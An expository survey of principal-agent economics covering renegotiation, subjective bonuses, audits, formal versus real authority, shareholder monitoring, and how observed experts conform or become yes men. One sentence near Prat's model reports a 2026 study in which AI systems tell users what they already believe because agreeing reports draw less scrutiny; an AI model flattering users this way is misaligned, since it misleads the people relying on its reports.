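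The evidence on this mechanism is indirect. By 1995, according to Schmidt, studies suggested that private firms were run more efficiently than state-owned ones in many industries, but not in all. Hold-up could explain this, but so could governments using state-owned firms to keep employment high. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to measure what the government knew about the firm's costs.

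### Changing the contract after the work is done

Renegotiation can destroy a promised reward as well. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, it harms the principal, but not because she knows too much.

Suppose the repairman dislikes risk and values a payment at its square root. A payment of 100 is worth 10 to him, and one of 25 is worth 5. The effort of taking care subtracts 3 from this value and raises the probability that the machine runs all year from 0.2 to 0.5. His best alternative to the job is worth 2. The cheapest contract that makes him willing to take care pays 100 if the machine runs all year and nothing if it doesn't. He expects 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 if he takes care and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if he shirks. The contract costs the owner 50 on average.

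Suppose the owner can change the contract after the repairman has serviced the machine but before the result is known. If she believes that he took care but cannot see it, she will offer him a guaranteed 25 instead, which a careful repairman values as much as the gamble. This would save her 25 on average. But a repairman who expects the offer will shirk, because his payoff is then 5 instead of 5 − 3 = 2.

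Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that renegotiation can help if the principal observes the agent's effort, even when no court could verify it. Suppose the owner sees whether the repairman took care. If he did, she offers him a guaranteed 25. If he didn't, the gamble is worth only 2 to him, so she offers him a guaranteed 4. Either way he ends up with 2, as he did under the original contract, so he is still willing to take care. The owner pays 25 instead of 50, the same amount she would pay for care if a court could verify it.

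More information helps here because an enforceable contract protects the repairman. He can turn down the owner's offer and keep the gamble, which is worth more to him if he took care. The repairman who paid for the course had no contract that rewarded speed, so he had no protection once the owner saw that he was fast. For more information to help in the example, the owner must also observe the repairman's care accurately and before the result is known.

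The principal may also lose less from renegotiation than the agent gains. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, analyses a two-stage project in which the agent has no money, as in Ohlendorf and Schmitz's model. The principal would like to pay for high effort in the second stage only if the first succeeds, because the chance to earn a rent in the second stage then makes the agent work harder in the first.

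Suppose effort costs 1 in each stage and raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.5, and each success is worth 6. By Schmitz's formulas, the principal gains 2.93 if she can rule out renegotiation. If she can't, she pays for effort even after a failure, and her gain falls to 2.67. The agent's gain rises from 0.67 to 1.33, so their combined gain is higher. Schmitz concludes that courts may be right not to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation.

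### Promises that no court enforces

Many rewards depend on a supervisor's judgement, which a court cannot check. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, asked when a worker can trust a firm to pay such a bonus. If the firm breaks its promise, the worker never trusts it again, and it has to rely on contracts based on an objective measure that a court can verify. The promise is credible if

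b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (T − F)

Here b is the bonus and δ is again the discount factor. The firm gains T per period, net of bonuses, while the worker trusts it, and F per period after trust has broken down.

Suppose the owner promises the repairman a bonus of 5 for careful work. Trust is worth 10 a period to her, a contract based only on the machine's running time is worth 4, and her discount factor δ is 0.5, so δ/(1 − δ) is 1. If she withheld the bonus, she would save 5 now but lose future gains worth 10 − 4 = 6. So she pays it, and the repairman can rely on her promise.

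Then a better meter raises the value of the contract that doesn't rely on trust from 4 to 6. Withholding the bonus still saves the owner 5, but she now loses only 10 − 6 = 4 by doing so. The repairman can see this and no longer believes her promise, so she has to use the contract based on the meter. Her gain falls from 10 to 6 because the meter improved. She would like to promise never to use it, but if trust did break down, both of them would want a contract based on it.

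The promise would survive if the meter also raised the value of the trusting relationship from 10 to at least 11, or if δ were at least 5/9. The example also assumes that a bonus below 5 would not get careful work. If a bonus of 4 were enough to get slightly less careful work, the owner could promise 4 instead and lose much less.

In Baker and colleagues' model, effort varies continuously and the firm can combine both kinds of bonus. They measure distortion by how much the link between the worker's effort and the objective measure varies from day to day, compared with the link between effort and his true contribution. The table gives results calculated from their formulas for one set of their values, scaled so that a successful contribution is worth 1,000.

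| Objective measure | Distortion | Bonus based on judgement | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 694 | 56 |
| Poor | 3.17 | 737 | 59 |
| Better | 0.92 | 0 | 23 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 63 |

A poor measure helps a little when the firm combines it with the bonus, because it makes the relationship more valuable and lets the firm credibly promise more. The measure could not support a profitable contract by itself, so a firm that broke its promise would still have to close down. As the measure improves further, the firm could break its promise and still make a profit, so the bonus it can credibly offer shrinks to zero. By that point its profit has fallen by more than half, and it recovers fully only when the measure is nearly perfect.

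Baker and colleagues support their model with case studies. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers received about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus based on their supervisors' ratings. The bonuses took about half of the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so it was strongly tempted to withhold them. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rates helped make the workers so productive that keeping their trust was worth more than withholding the bonuses. At O. M. Scott, a former division of the conglomerate ITT, new owners introduced better financial measures and relied more on supervisors' judgement. Both cases illustrate how objective measures can support a promise, but neither shows a promise failing because measurement improved, so the evidence for that half of the theory is weaker.

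### Lighter checks as a reward

A principal can also reward good conduct by checking less often. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies this in a long relationship with a fixed wage. In one example, a visa officer must make an effort to find out whether an applicant qualifies, and may favour one decision whatever the facts. The immigration authority can check the officer's files at a cost, lighten his workload or dismiss him. It dismisses him if a check shows that he did not do the work or decided against the evidence.

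In the equilibrium that is best for the principal, she checks less often after a check has confirmed that the agent complied. His reward, however, is a lighter workload rather than fewer checks, as she later lets him shirk some of the time. This gives him more to lose if she catches him shirking before then, so she can check less often in every period leading up to it. The shirking hurts her only at the end, while she saves on checks in all the earlier periods. Ahmadzadeh therefore finds that lightening the workload somewhat is always worthwhile, provided that checks cost something.

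The agent has to wait longer for his reward when checks are cheaper. In a simplified version, the agent has no bias and the principal can commit to letting him rest for good. Rewarding him after a single successful check is worthwhile only if the cost of a check is above a certain threshold. If the wage is twice the cost of his effort and a check costs a tenth of that threshold, Ahmadzadeh's formula implies that the reward is worthwhile only after about 28 successful checks. Without commitment, the principal cannot promise permanent rest, since she would rather dismiss an agent who will never work again. She can promise only occasional rest, which she is willing to grant because she still expects to gain from his later work.

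If checks were free, this principal would not need such a promise. She could check every decision, and an agent who valued his job enough would always comply, which would give her the highest payoff possible in the model. Free checks can make a principal worse off only if leaving the agent unchecked makes him more useful to her in some other way, for example because he accepts lower pay in return.

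A last example, again with numbers that are not from the literature, shows how this could happen. Suppose the owner gains 10 a period if the repairman trusts her not to check, and 9 minus the cost of the check if he expects one every period. If she checked once when he didn't expect it, she could find reasons to withhold 4 of his pay, but he would find out and never trust her again. As before, δ is 0.5.

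If a check costs 2, she gains 4 − 2 = 2 now by breaking her word and loses 10 − 7 = 3 in future gains, so she keeps it. If checks are free, she gains 4 by breaking it and loses only 10 − 9 = 1. The repairman therefore no longer believes her, and she ends up with 9 instead of 10. In this example, the promise holds only if a check costs at least 1.5. A lower cost increases both her gain from an unexpected check and what she earns without his trust. The better meter undid the promise of a bonus in the same way.

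The promise is weaker still if he cannot tell whether she has checked. Ahmadzadeh assumes that both sides see every check. If the owner could check in secret and hide her reason for withholding pay, she would lose no trust by doing so, and only a checking cost of at least 4 would stop her. A principal who can check in secret and at no cost therefore cannot credibly promise not to check unless something other than her word prevents her.

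## Close supervision and the agent's initiative

So far the owner has known what she wanted from the repairman. But a principal often hires an agent partly because she doesn't know what should be done. Suppose the machine has become too slow and the repairman has to propose a way of rebuilding it. He must study the possible designs before he can recommend one, and she may study them too. If she finds out which design is best for her, she will order it regardless of what he recommends. The more likely she is to find out, the less reason he has to study the designs.

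Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They credit Riordan, Crémer and Schmidt with the observation that too much information can hurt a principal, and add a theory of who controls decisions in practice. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. A subordinate has real authority when his superior knows too little to do anything except approve his proposal.

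### How the principal's knowledge replaces the agent's

The model has at least three possible projects, which all look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither the principal nor the agent would choose a project blindly. The agent has probability e of learning what every project is worth, at a cost of g_A(e), and otherwise learns nothing. The principal has probability E of learning the same, at a cost of g_P(E). Her favourite project is worth B to her and βb to him on average. His favourite is worth b to him and αB to her. The fraction α measures congruence, or how far his favourite also serves her. She pays him a fixed wage, and no contract can describe the projects in advance, so they can agree beforehand only on who will decide.

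If the principal keeps the right to decide, the payoffs are

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g_P(E)

u_A = E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

When she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. When only he knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. When neither knows, they do nothing. Each side searches until a little more search would cost as much as it brings:

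(1 − αe)·B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)·b = g_A′(e)

The first condition implies that the principal searches more if she has a lot at stake, if congruence is low, or if the agent is unlikely to have found anything. The second implies that the agent searches less when the principal is more likely to be informed, because his findings affect the choice only when she has none of her own, which happens with probability 1 − E.

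The fraction β doesn't appear in the second condition, so the agent reduces his search by the same amount whether he dislikes the principal's favourite or likes it as much as his own. In the first case he searches less because she would overrule him, and in the second because she may find it for him.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checks on taxpayers or borrowers, where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct and more checking makes the agent behave better. But when the agent's task is to find out what should be done, the more the principal knows, the less the outcome depends on the agent's effort.

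### Some knowledge can be worse than none

A simplified case shows how large the loss can be. Let B and b both equal 1, and let search cost the agent e²/2, so that he chooses e = 1 − E. Suppose the principal's information is free and comes from a source that works with probability E. Her payoff is then

E + α(1 − E)²

One factor of 1 − E is the chance that she doesn't know, and the other is the agent's search. With α = 0.9, the results are:

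| Chance that she knows (E) | Agent's search (e) | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the principal knows nothing (E = 0), the agent always finds his favourite project, which is nearly as good for her as her own. Her payoff is lowest at E = 0.44, where there is about a one-in-four chance that neither of them has found anything. She does better than at E = 0 only if E is above 0.89. Her payoff is highest at E = 1, where she no longer needs him to search. Partial monitoring can therefore be worse for her than none.

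Suppose E rises from zero to 0.01. The principal now gets 1 instead of 0.9 in one case in a hundred, which raises her average payoff by 0.001. But the agent's search also falls by 0.01, which lowers it by 0.009. In general, a small increase in E from zero adds 1 − α per unit to her average payoff and subtracts α, so it makes her worse off if α is above one half.

If α is below one half, the principal's payoff rises with E from 0 to 1, so monitoring never hurts her. The agent's favourite is then worth so little to her that she gains more by choosing for herself than she loses from his weaker search. The most she can lose from monitoring is 0.18 when α is 0.9, but less than 0.02 when α is 0.6. In this example, a principal whose agent largely shares her aims can lose the most from partial monitoring.

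The threshold of one half depends on the cost of search. If search cost the agent e² instead of e²/2, he would find a project at most half the time, and monitoring would not hurt the principal at any level of congruence.

### Ways to keep from interfering

A principal who could promise to disregard her information would keep the 0.90. But if she learns what the projects are worth after the agent has searched and made his proposal, she gains 0.1 on average by choosing her own favourite. Because he expects her to do this, she can gain from anything that keeps her from learning or from deciding.

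One such thing is the cost of information. Suppose learning with probability E costs the principal cE²/2, and she and the agent decide at the same time how hard to search. With α = 0.9 and c = 2, she learns with probability 0.09 and he with probability 0.91, which leaves her with 0.83 after costs. If c falls to 1.1, each learns with probability one half and she is left with only 0.59. She searches this much because she takes his effort as given, even though he has reduced it in expectation of her search. If c is 1 or less, she always learns and is left with 1 − c/2, which is more than 0.90 only if c is below 0.2.

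A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. If c is 1.1 but she divides her attention equally among five agents, she learns about each one's projects with probability 0.02, and her payoff per agent rises from 0.59 to 0.88, before any fixed cost of employing them. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should always hire more subordinates than would be profitable if their behaviour stayed the same, because each then knows that his overloaded superior will mostly leave him alone. They add in a footnote that the principal would do better to hire fewer subordinates and commit to playing golf, but nobody would believe her, since she would rather spend the free time checking proposals.

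Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, the principal gives the proposal only a quick look, because a longer investigation would use up time when the product could be earning money.

She can also delegate the right to decide. The agent then searches until

(1 − βE)·b = g_A′(e)

so he searches more than before unless β is 1. If he finds nothing, she can still suggest her own favourite. With α = 0.9 and E = 0.44, delegation raises her payoff from 0.72 to 0.86 if her favourite is worth only a fifth as much to him as his own. But if β is 0.9, her payoff stays at about 0.72, because he still relies on her to find a project that he will like. Delegation assures him that she won't overrule him, but he can still leave the work to her.

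Whether the principal delegates also affects what the agent tells her. Suppose he has information that would make her search easier. If she has the right to decide, he keeps quiet when β is less than e, because he expects to do better if she is uninformed. If he has the right to decide, telling her can only help him. A principal who keeps her authority may therefore learn less when their interests conflict, though Aghion and Tirole find that she can learn more by keeping it if their interests are close and explaining things to her takes effort.

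A patient principal may keep a promise not to interfere in order to protect her reputation. Suppose the agent's favourite option is worthless to her whenever it differs from her own. Overruling him then gains her 1 now, but if agents come to expect her to interfere whenever she can, her payoff drops from 0.90 to 0.72 in every later period. She keeps her promise if δ/(1 − δ) × 0.18 is at least 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.85. She would also have to refuse to help an agent who has found nothing, or he would rely on her help as Crémer's division managers rely on a second chance.

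A principal finds it harder to stay out when the agent's project would do damage. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she may do best with a reputation for overruling subordinates only in such cases. A similar arrangement lets the agent start without approval but allows the principal to stop the project later at a high cost, so she will stop it only if the alternative is worth much more.

### Large shareholders

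A company's shareholders have the same difficulty with its manager. A small shareholder has little reason to examine the manager's decisions, because most of the benefit would go to the other shareholders. A large shareholder has more reason to do so, and can prevent the manager from diverting money to himself or to projects that only expand what he controls.

In *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) pointed out a cost of tight control by shareholders. Even if such control is efficient once the manager has acted, the prospect of it threatens what he hoped to gain. He therefore shows less initiative and makes fewer of the investments that no contract can cover. Dispersed ownership leaves him some discretion, and shareholders may be better off as a result.

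In *Agency conflicts, ownership concentration, and legal shareholder protection* (Burkart and Panunzi, 2006), the manager decides whether to make an effort, and a large shareholder then decides how closely to monitor him. A numerical example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect of the size of the shareholder's stake. The effort costs the manager 10 and gives him a 50% chance of finding a project worth 100. Without monitoring, he can divert 30 of the 100 to himself. If he finds a project, the shareholder can reduce the diversion by d at a cost of d²/40. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company chooses d = 20s.

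| Large shareholder's stake | Amount the manager can divert | Does he make the effort? | Shareholders' average gain after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 30 | Yes | 35 |
| Half | 20 | Yes | 38.75 |
| All | 10 | No | 0 |

The manager finds a project only half the time, so he makes the effort only if he expects to divert at least 20. A shareholder with more than half the shares would like to promise him that much. But the manager knows that once he has found the project, the shareholder will gain by monitoring more closely, so he doesn't make the effort. A stake of one half gives just enough monitoring. A sole owner could instead get him to make the effort by paying a bonus of 10 for a successful project, but would gain only 35 after the bonus and the cost of monitoring. Burkart and Panunzi likewise find that shareholders may have to limit the size of the block or offer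 a higher wage.

Like monitoring, laws against diverting company money protect shareholders but make the manager's effort less rewarding to him. Studies show that ownership is on average more concentrated in countries where the law protects shareholders poorly, which fits the usual view that large shareholders make up for weak laws. Burkart and Panunzi show that stronger laws can also go with more concentrated ownership, and cite a study of Italy that found no consistent relationship. These patterns are only indirect evidence about initiative, because the studies measure ownership rather than how hard managers look for projects.

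Rules that limit intervention by large shareholders may protect small shareholders from them, but may also give managers more discretion and more scope to abuse it. A survey of corporate governance by Becht and colleagues treats this as a basic dilemma.

### When paying for initiative removes the loss

In the simplified case, the agent earns a fixed wage. Giving him a share of the profit, the obvious way to encourage him to search, can leave the principal worse off. Suppose again that α, the chance that both have the same favourite project, is 0.9, that E is 0.44, and that the agent values money at its face value. If he receives a tenth of the profit from any successful project, his search rises only from 0.56 to 0.61. The principal also has to pay him for projects that she found herself, so her payoff falls from 0.72 to 0.67.

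The principal would do better to pay for the search itself, if she could observe it. Paying the agent 0.10 to search until he was certain to succeed would raise her payoff to 0.85. If the contract could also fine him for not searching, she could cut this payment to 0.04. He would then be as well off as under a principal who knew nothing, and she would again get 0.90. Partial monitoring therefore causes no loss when a contract can both reward search and punish its absence. Such contracts are seldom possible in practice, because the principal may be unable to tell an agent who searched hard and found nothing from one who never searched.

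In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the principal chooses how much to learn, so giving the agent a share of the profit has a further effect. A bonus reduces what the principal keeps from a good project, so she has less reason to investigate and the agent gains real authority. Aghion and Tirole see this pattern in the business historian Alfred Chandler's description of General Electric in the 1980s. Head office paid little attention to the managers of its mature businesses, who worked under strict budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in high-technology businesses such as aircraft engines, where good bonuses were harder to design. This example only illustrates the model, since head office may have had other reasons to watch its newer businesses closely.

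Giving an agent more freedom does not always make him search more. In *Constraining to Motivate* (2021), an agent who cares about his reputation often picks a moderate option without finding out whether it is right. The principal can make staying uninformed worse for him by restricting the options. According to *Making Information More Valuable* (2022), Szalay found in 2005 that ruling out intermediate actions can strengthen an agent's incentive to gather information, even if he and the principal would agree on the best action once they had it. That result requires the principal to know what the agent believes at the start and how he can learn more. A principal who wants initiative may therefore benefit from limiting the agent's choices beforehand, provided she doesn't overrule the one he makes.

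Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in a laboratory experiment with 504 participants. Principals who kept control and learned the projects' values chose their own favourite every time. Search effort also varied with the size of the conflict of interest in the direction the model predicts. But between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates didn't search at all, although a little search cost almost nothing. Fehr and colleagues suggest that these subordinates wanted to avoid the regret of searching in vain. Such regret would reduce initiative further than the model predicts, and so would resentment if subordinates saw supervision as a sign of distrust.

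The principals were also reluctant to give up control. When delegating would have raised their expected earnings, they delegated only about 40 percent of the time. In a longer version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, the rate was only 56.5 percent in the second half. Principals were less likely to delegate again after their agents had overruled them.

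## Agents who know their actions are watched may conform

A principal who never overrules her agent may still influence him by watching what he chooses. If his future depends on how able she thinks he is, he has a reason to choose what she expects an able agent to choose, even when he knows of something better. Prat models this reputation incentive with an expert who takes one of two actions for the principal. The right action depends on the state of the world, and the expert gets a private signal about that state. Able experts get more accurate signals, but nobody knows who is able, not even the expert himself. The job takes no effort, and he cares only about his reputation.

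The principal may see whether the agent's choice turned out to be right, and she may also see the choice itself. For an investor, the result is the return on her fund and the choice is the portfolio the manager picked. In Holmström's and Crémer's models, the agent makes less effort when the principal knows more, but the information at least helps her tell good agents from bad ones. In Prat's model, seeing the choice can worsen both the agent's decisions and the principal's selection of agents.

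### Why an expert hides an unusual finding

A numerical example, not Prat's own, shows how this happens. An owner asks an expert whether state A or state B holds, and her staff act on his answer. State A has probability 0.8. Half of the experts are able and see the true state. The rest get a signal that is right 85% of the time. The owner learns the true state only 10% of the time.

Suppose first that she never sees the answers and learns only, in that one case in ten, whether the expert was right. A right answer raises her estimate of the chance that he is able from 0.50 to 0.5/0.925 = 0.54, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The expert therefore wants to be right as often as possible. State B is unusual, but after a signal of B its probability is still 0.76, so he reports whatever signal he gets. Experts are then right 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 92.5% of the time.

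Now suppose she sees every answer. If experts go on reporting honestly, the able ones name B 20% of the time and the others 29%, because the others sometimes mistake A for B. She would then judge them as follows:

| What the owner learns | Chance that the expert is able |
|---|---|
| He said A, true state unknown | 0.53 |
| He said B, true state unknown | 0.41 |
| He was right | 0.54 |
| He was wrong | 0 |

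An expert whose signal is B can expect the principal to put his ability at 0.41 on average if he says B, whether or not the true state comes out. If he says A, she puts it at 0.53 in the nine cases out of ten where the state stays unknown. In the tenth, he will probably turn out to have been wrong, so his average there is only 0.245 × 0.54 = 0.13. His overall average from saying A is 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.49, so he says A.

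Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, but every expert saying A is. The owner then learns nothing and keeps her estimate at 0.50. If she takes an unexpected B to mean that the expert saw B, naming it would lower his reputation to 0.41. Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 80%, which she could have had by assuming A and hiring nobody. She can't get experts with signal B to name it even some of the time, because as long as the others say A, joining them is worth at least 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, compared with 0.41 for naming B.

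Honesty becomes possible again if she learns the true state more often. Let r be the probability that she does. An expert with signal B is willing to name it if

0.408 ≥ (1 − r) × 0.530 + r × 0.132

which holds when r is at least 0.306, or about 31%. Above that level, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the one in which everyone says A doesn't disappear. If nobody ever names B, an expert who does so still looks worse than average.

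It also matters which answers the owner checks. The 31% applies to answers of A, because an expert with signal B has to fear a check on a false A. Checking every B does nothing to encourage him to report his signal, since he can expect an average of 0.41 for doing so with or without a check. Many people would nevertheless look into a surprising answer and accept an expected one. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a related problem, in which AI systems tell users what they already believe. The system does this because reports that confirm the user's view receive less scrutiny, even though nobody in the model rewards agreement.

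### Prat's condition

In the example, experts conform because the owner rarely finds out whether they were right. Prat shows that they may conform even if she always finds out.

Prat describes a fund manager who can invest in blue chips or in small technology firms. Technology firms are harder to judge, so ability matters more for knowing when to buy them. In his simplest numerical example, put in these terms, each kind of share is equally likely to do better, and half of managers are able. Able managers always recognise when technology shares will do better, but when blue chips will do better, their signal is no better than a coin toss. Other managers' signals are no better than a coin toss in either case.

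If investors see only returns, managers follow their signals and are right 5/8 of the time. If investors also saw the portfolios and managers kept following their signals, a manager who bought technology shares would have a 2/3 chance of being skilled if he was right and a 1/2 chance if he was wrong. One who bought blue chips would have a 1/2 chance if he was right and none if he was wrong. A manager would therefore look at least as good for buying technology, whichever shares did better, so managers stop following their signals. They are then right only half the time, and investors can no longer tell who is skilled.

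Prat's general condition compares how much ability matters in each state. Call the states 0 and 1 and let p be the probability of state 1. Let R be the able expert's advantage in accuracy over the unable one in state 0, divided by his advantage in state 1. Let m₀ and m₁ be the probabilities that an expert of unknown ability gets signal 1 in each state. If the principal always sees both the choice and the result, experts can be honest if and only if

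p/(1 − p) × m₀/m₁ ≤ R ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₀)/(1 − m₁)

Outside these limits, one signal is so much better news about the expert's ability than the other that he always wants to seem to have received it. For the fund managers, R is 0, below the lower limit of 2/3, so the condition fails. They would be honest if able managers recognised a good time for blue chips at least three times out of four. With A as state 1, the owner's expert has an R of 1, which is between his limits of 0.32 and 49, so he would report honestly if the true state always became known.

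If the condition holds, the principal should observe the agent's choice, because she learns more about his ability without changing his behavior. Otherwise, she should commit to not observing it. This commitment is hardest to make when it matters most, because a large difference in what the two choices reveal makes the commitment more important but also makes looking worthwhile afterwards.

The owner has this problem. Suppose she has promised not to read the answers, experts are honest, and she replaces any expert who seems less likely than a newcomer to be able. Judging by results alone, she has an able expert for the next job with probability 0.504. If she broke her promise and read the answers, the probability would rise to 0.524. But if experts expect her to read them, they will all say A, and the probability will fall to 0.500.

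The result assumes that the expert's payoff rises in proportion to the principal's belief, that no long-term contract rewards him for being right, and that he doesn't know how able he is. If he did know, he could also show confidence by choosing the less expected action. Prat examined this case in a longer version of the paper and found a weaker tendency to conform, but the main results still held.

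Agents may want to seem loyal as well as clever. In *Government transparency and policymaking*, Fox considers a lawmaker who understands the issues better than voters do, but whom voters suspect of being an ideologue. In this case too, making the lawmaker's policy choices easier to identify can have bad consequences.

### Seeing choices is safer when results are known

An expert who goes against his signal is more likely to be wrong, so he risks more by doing it when the principal is likely to find out. Prat concludes that the two kinds of transparency are complements. For any probability that the principal sees the result, there is a highest probability of seeing the choice at which honest reporting survives, and this limit never falls as results become easier to see. For the owner's expert, his formula gives these limits, provided that the expert can't predict which answers she will see:

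| Chance that she learns whether he was right | Largest share of answers she can see |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 31% or more | 100% |

This suggests keeping a decision private until its effects start to show. A health reform, for instance, is public at once but may take years to judge. Prat points out that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, releases working papers only when the decision takes effect. In the Watergate case of 1974, the US Supreme Court argued that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". These rules fit the model, but governments have other reasons for secrecy, including a wish to avoid blame. Economists have looked for conformity more directly in the transcripts of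 Federal Reserve meetings.

Prat also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which suggested that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds. This was surprising because professional investors with large stakes watch pension funds closely and discuss strategy with the managers, while people who buy mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. Managers who have to explain their choices may prefer ones that sound clever. But this was only one of several explanations the study offered, and comparing two industries can't separate the effect of being watched from other differences between them.

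Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that an expert who expects the principal to learn the consequences of a decision may become more likely to choose whatever is probably true. This can hurt the principal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

In the owner's example, honest experts wrongly name B in 6% of cases and miss it in 1.5%, while experts who always say A never wrongly name B but miss it in 20%. If a false B costs more than about three times as much as a missed one, the owner does better when experts conform. If she reads every answer and her staff always act on it, raising r from 10% to 100% could then make her worse off. She would want an expert to name B only when he was very sure, but his reputation depends on being right, regardless of what his mistakes cost her.

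### Advisers who are blamed only for what they propose

Everyone can see when a risky project fails after an adviser recommends it, but nobody finds out what a good project would have earned if he turns it down. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, show that an adviser who shares the organisation's aims will still recommend too few risky projects. Safe advice leaves his reputation unchanged, while a risky recommendation he is only just willing to make lowers it on average.

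A bonus for success is an expensive way to make the adviser bolder. Suppose the organisation wants him to recommend a project with a 50% chance of success, and he needs 1 more in expected pay to do so. Either a bonus of 2 for success or a payment of 2 after failure would provide this. But most of the projects he recommends look better than this one. If they succeed 70% of the time on average, the bonus costs 1.4 per recommendation and the payment after failure only 0.6. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that paying only after failure is always the cheapest way to reach a given level of boldness, provided that the adviser still prefers his projects to succeed. Instead of paying cash, the organisation could promise not to cut his responsibilities after a failed project.

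However, the organisation should never remove all of the agent's excess caution. The last few projects he would add barely cover their costs, and to get him to propose them, the organisation would have to pay him more after every failure.

An internal review that stops bad projects can also protect an adviser's reputation if its vetoes stay confidential. Outsiders then can't distinguish a veto from safe advice, so he needs less compensation for taking risks. A veto that outsiders can see hurts his reputation as much as a failure would. This argument applies only while he is too cautious, and a strong enough review could make him too bold. His excessive caution also depends on his not knowing his own ability, since other work cited by Lukyanov and colleagues found that advisers who know theirs may take too many risks.

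### Yes men

When a question never gets a clear answer, a manager can judge a worker's report only by her own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that if she also has to pay him to make an effort, he can have a reason to study her opinion as well as the question. For example, he might be looking for the best setting for a machine. She has her own estimate, and he has some idea of what it is. If nobody will ever learn more, she can reward good work only by paying him for coming close to her estimate, as the blog Overcoming Bias explains in *Why Yes Men*.

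Suppose his own work suggests a setting of 100, but he has heard that she favours 120. Suppose also that the rumour and his own work are equally good guides to her estimate, so that his best guess of it is 110. These numbers, which are not Prendergast's, show how stronger incentives can buy agreement. Let her deduct b × (his report − her estimate)² from his pay, and let his dislike of lying cost him k × (his report − 100)². His best report is

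(110b + 100k)/(b + k)

With no incentive pay, he reports 100. If b equals k, he reports 105, and if b is three times k, he reports 107.5. The manager can't simply subtract the flattery, because she doesn't know what he has heard. For example, if b equals k, he would also report 105 if his own work suggested 110 and he had heard that she favoured 90.

The manager therefore has to choose between effort and honesty. If pay doesn't depend on the report, the worker tells the truth but has no reason to find out much. Prendergast shows that a firm may still prefer this to incentive pay, and that the problem makes it likely to centralise more decisions. The loss arises even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the manager isn't vain, as long as she wants him to work.

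Prendergast doesn't show that closer monitoring makes workers conform. As Prat notes, Prendergast compares ways of paying a worker, while Prat compares what the principal sees. Prendergast's worker also has no reputation to protect. The harm comes from what the worker knows about the manager's opinion, so the manager would do best to hide it until the worker has finished. One objection, made on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that real managers of yes men make their views clear. The blog post's suggested reasons are that these managers want to show dominance, or that their own superiors will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Prendergast's model doesn't explain why managers would want to show dominance or why superiors would judge them this way. Prendergast later turned to evidence from the police.

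He also doesn't show that every contract forces this choice. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, found that a well-designed contract gets the worker to both make the effort and report truthfully, with no loss of efficiency. In the machine example, the manager could ask the worker for two numbers, his own finding and what he has heard about her view, and pay him according to how close their average came to her estimate. If he told the truth, the average would be his best guess of her estimate, so he could gain nothing by changing either number. But she would have to know how reliable his two sources are, and he would have to admit that he has been finding out what she thinks.

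Later information can reduce this conformity, as it does in Prat's model. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for a promotion by making investment decisions. The employees agree too much with their supervisor when the supervisor's opinion is strong and little evidence arrives afterwards. The firm may respond by raising the reward for promotion, whereas the firm in Prendergast's model may drop incentive pay altogether.

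Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that if a firm checks supervisors' decisions directly to prevent favouritism, it risks turning the supervisors into yes men as well. The firm may do better with bureaucratic rules for rewards, or with wages that depend more on the job and less on the supervisor's judgement.

### When seeing the work makes agents try harder

Prat's expert only has to make a decision. If the agent also has to carry it out, he may have a reason to do it well when the principal can see his work. In *Motivating Careerists*, Liu (2020) analyses an official who knows whether a reform suits local conditions and decides whether to attempt it and how hard to work on it. The principal would like to keep officials who want good reforms to succeed, but not those who oppose any change.

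An official may be able to prove that he supports reform by working hard where the principal can see it. Suppose his post is worth 3 to him and effort e lowers his payoff by 4e², where e is also the probability that a good reform succeeds. An official who opposes reform loses 1 by carrying one out. He would still pretend to support it to keep his post as long as 3 − 1 − 4e² is above zero, which holds up to an effort of about 0.71. A supporter gains 1 if the reform succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. With no post at stake, he would put in only 0.25 if he went ahead at all. When the principal can see his effort, he can raise it to 0.71 to distinguish himself from the opponents and keep his post. These numbers are not Liu's, but they follow his description of how visible work can motivate an official.

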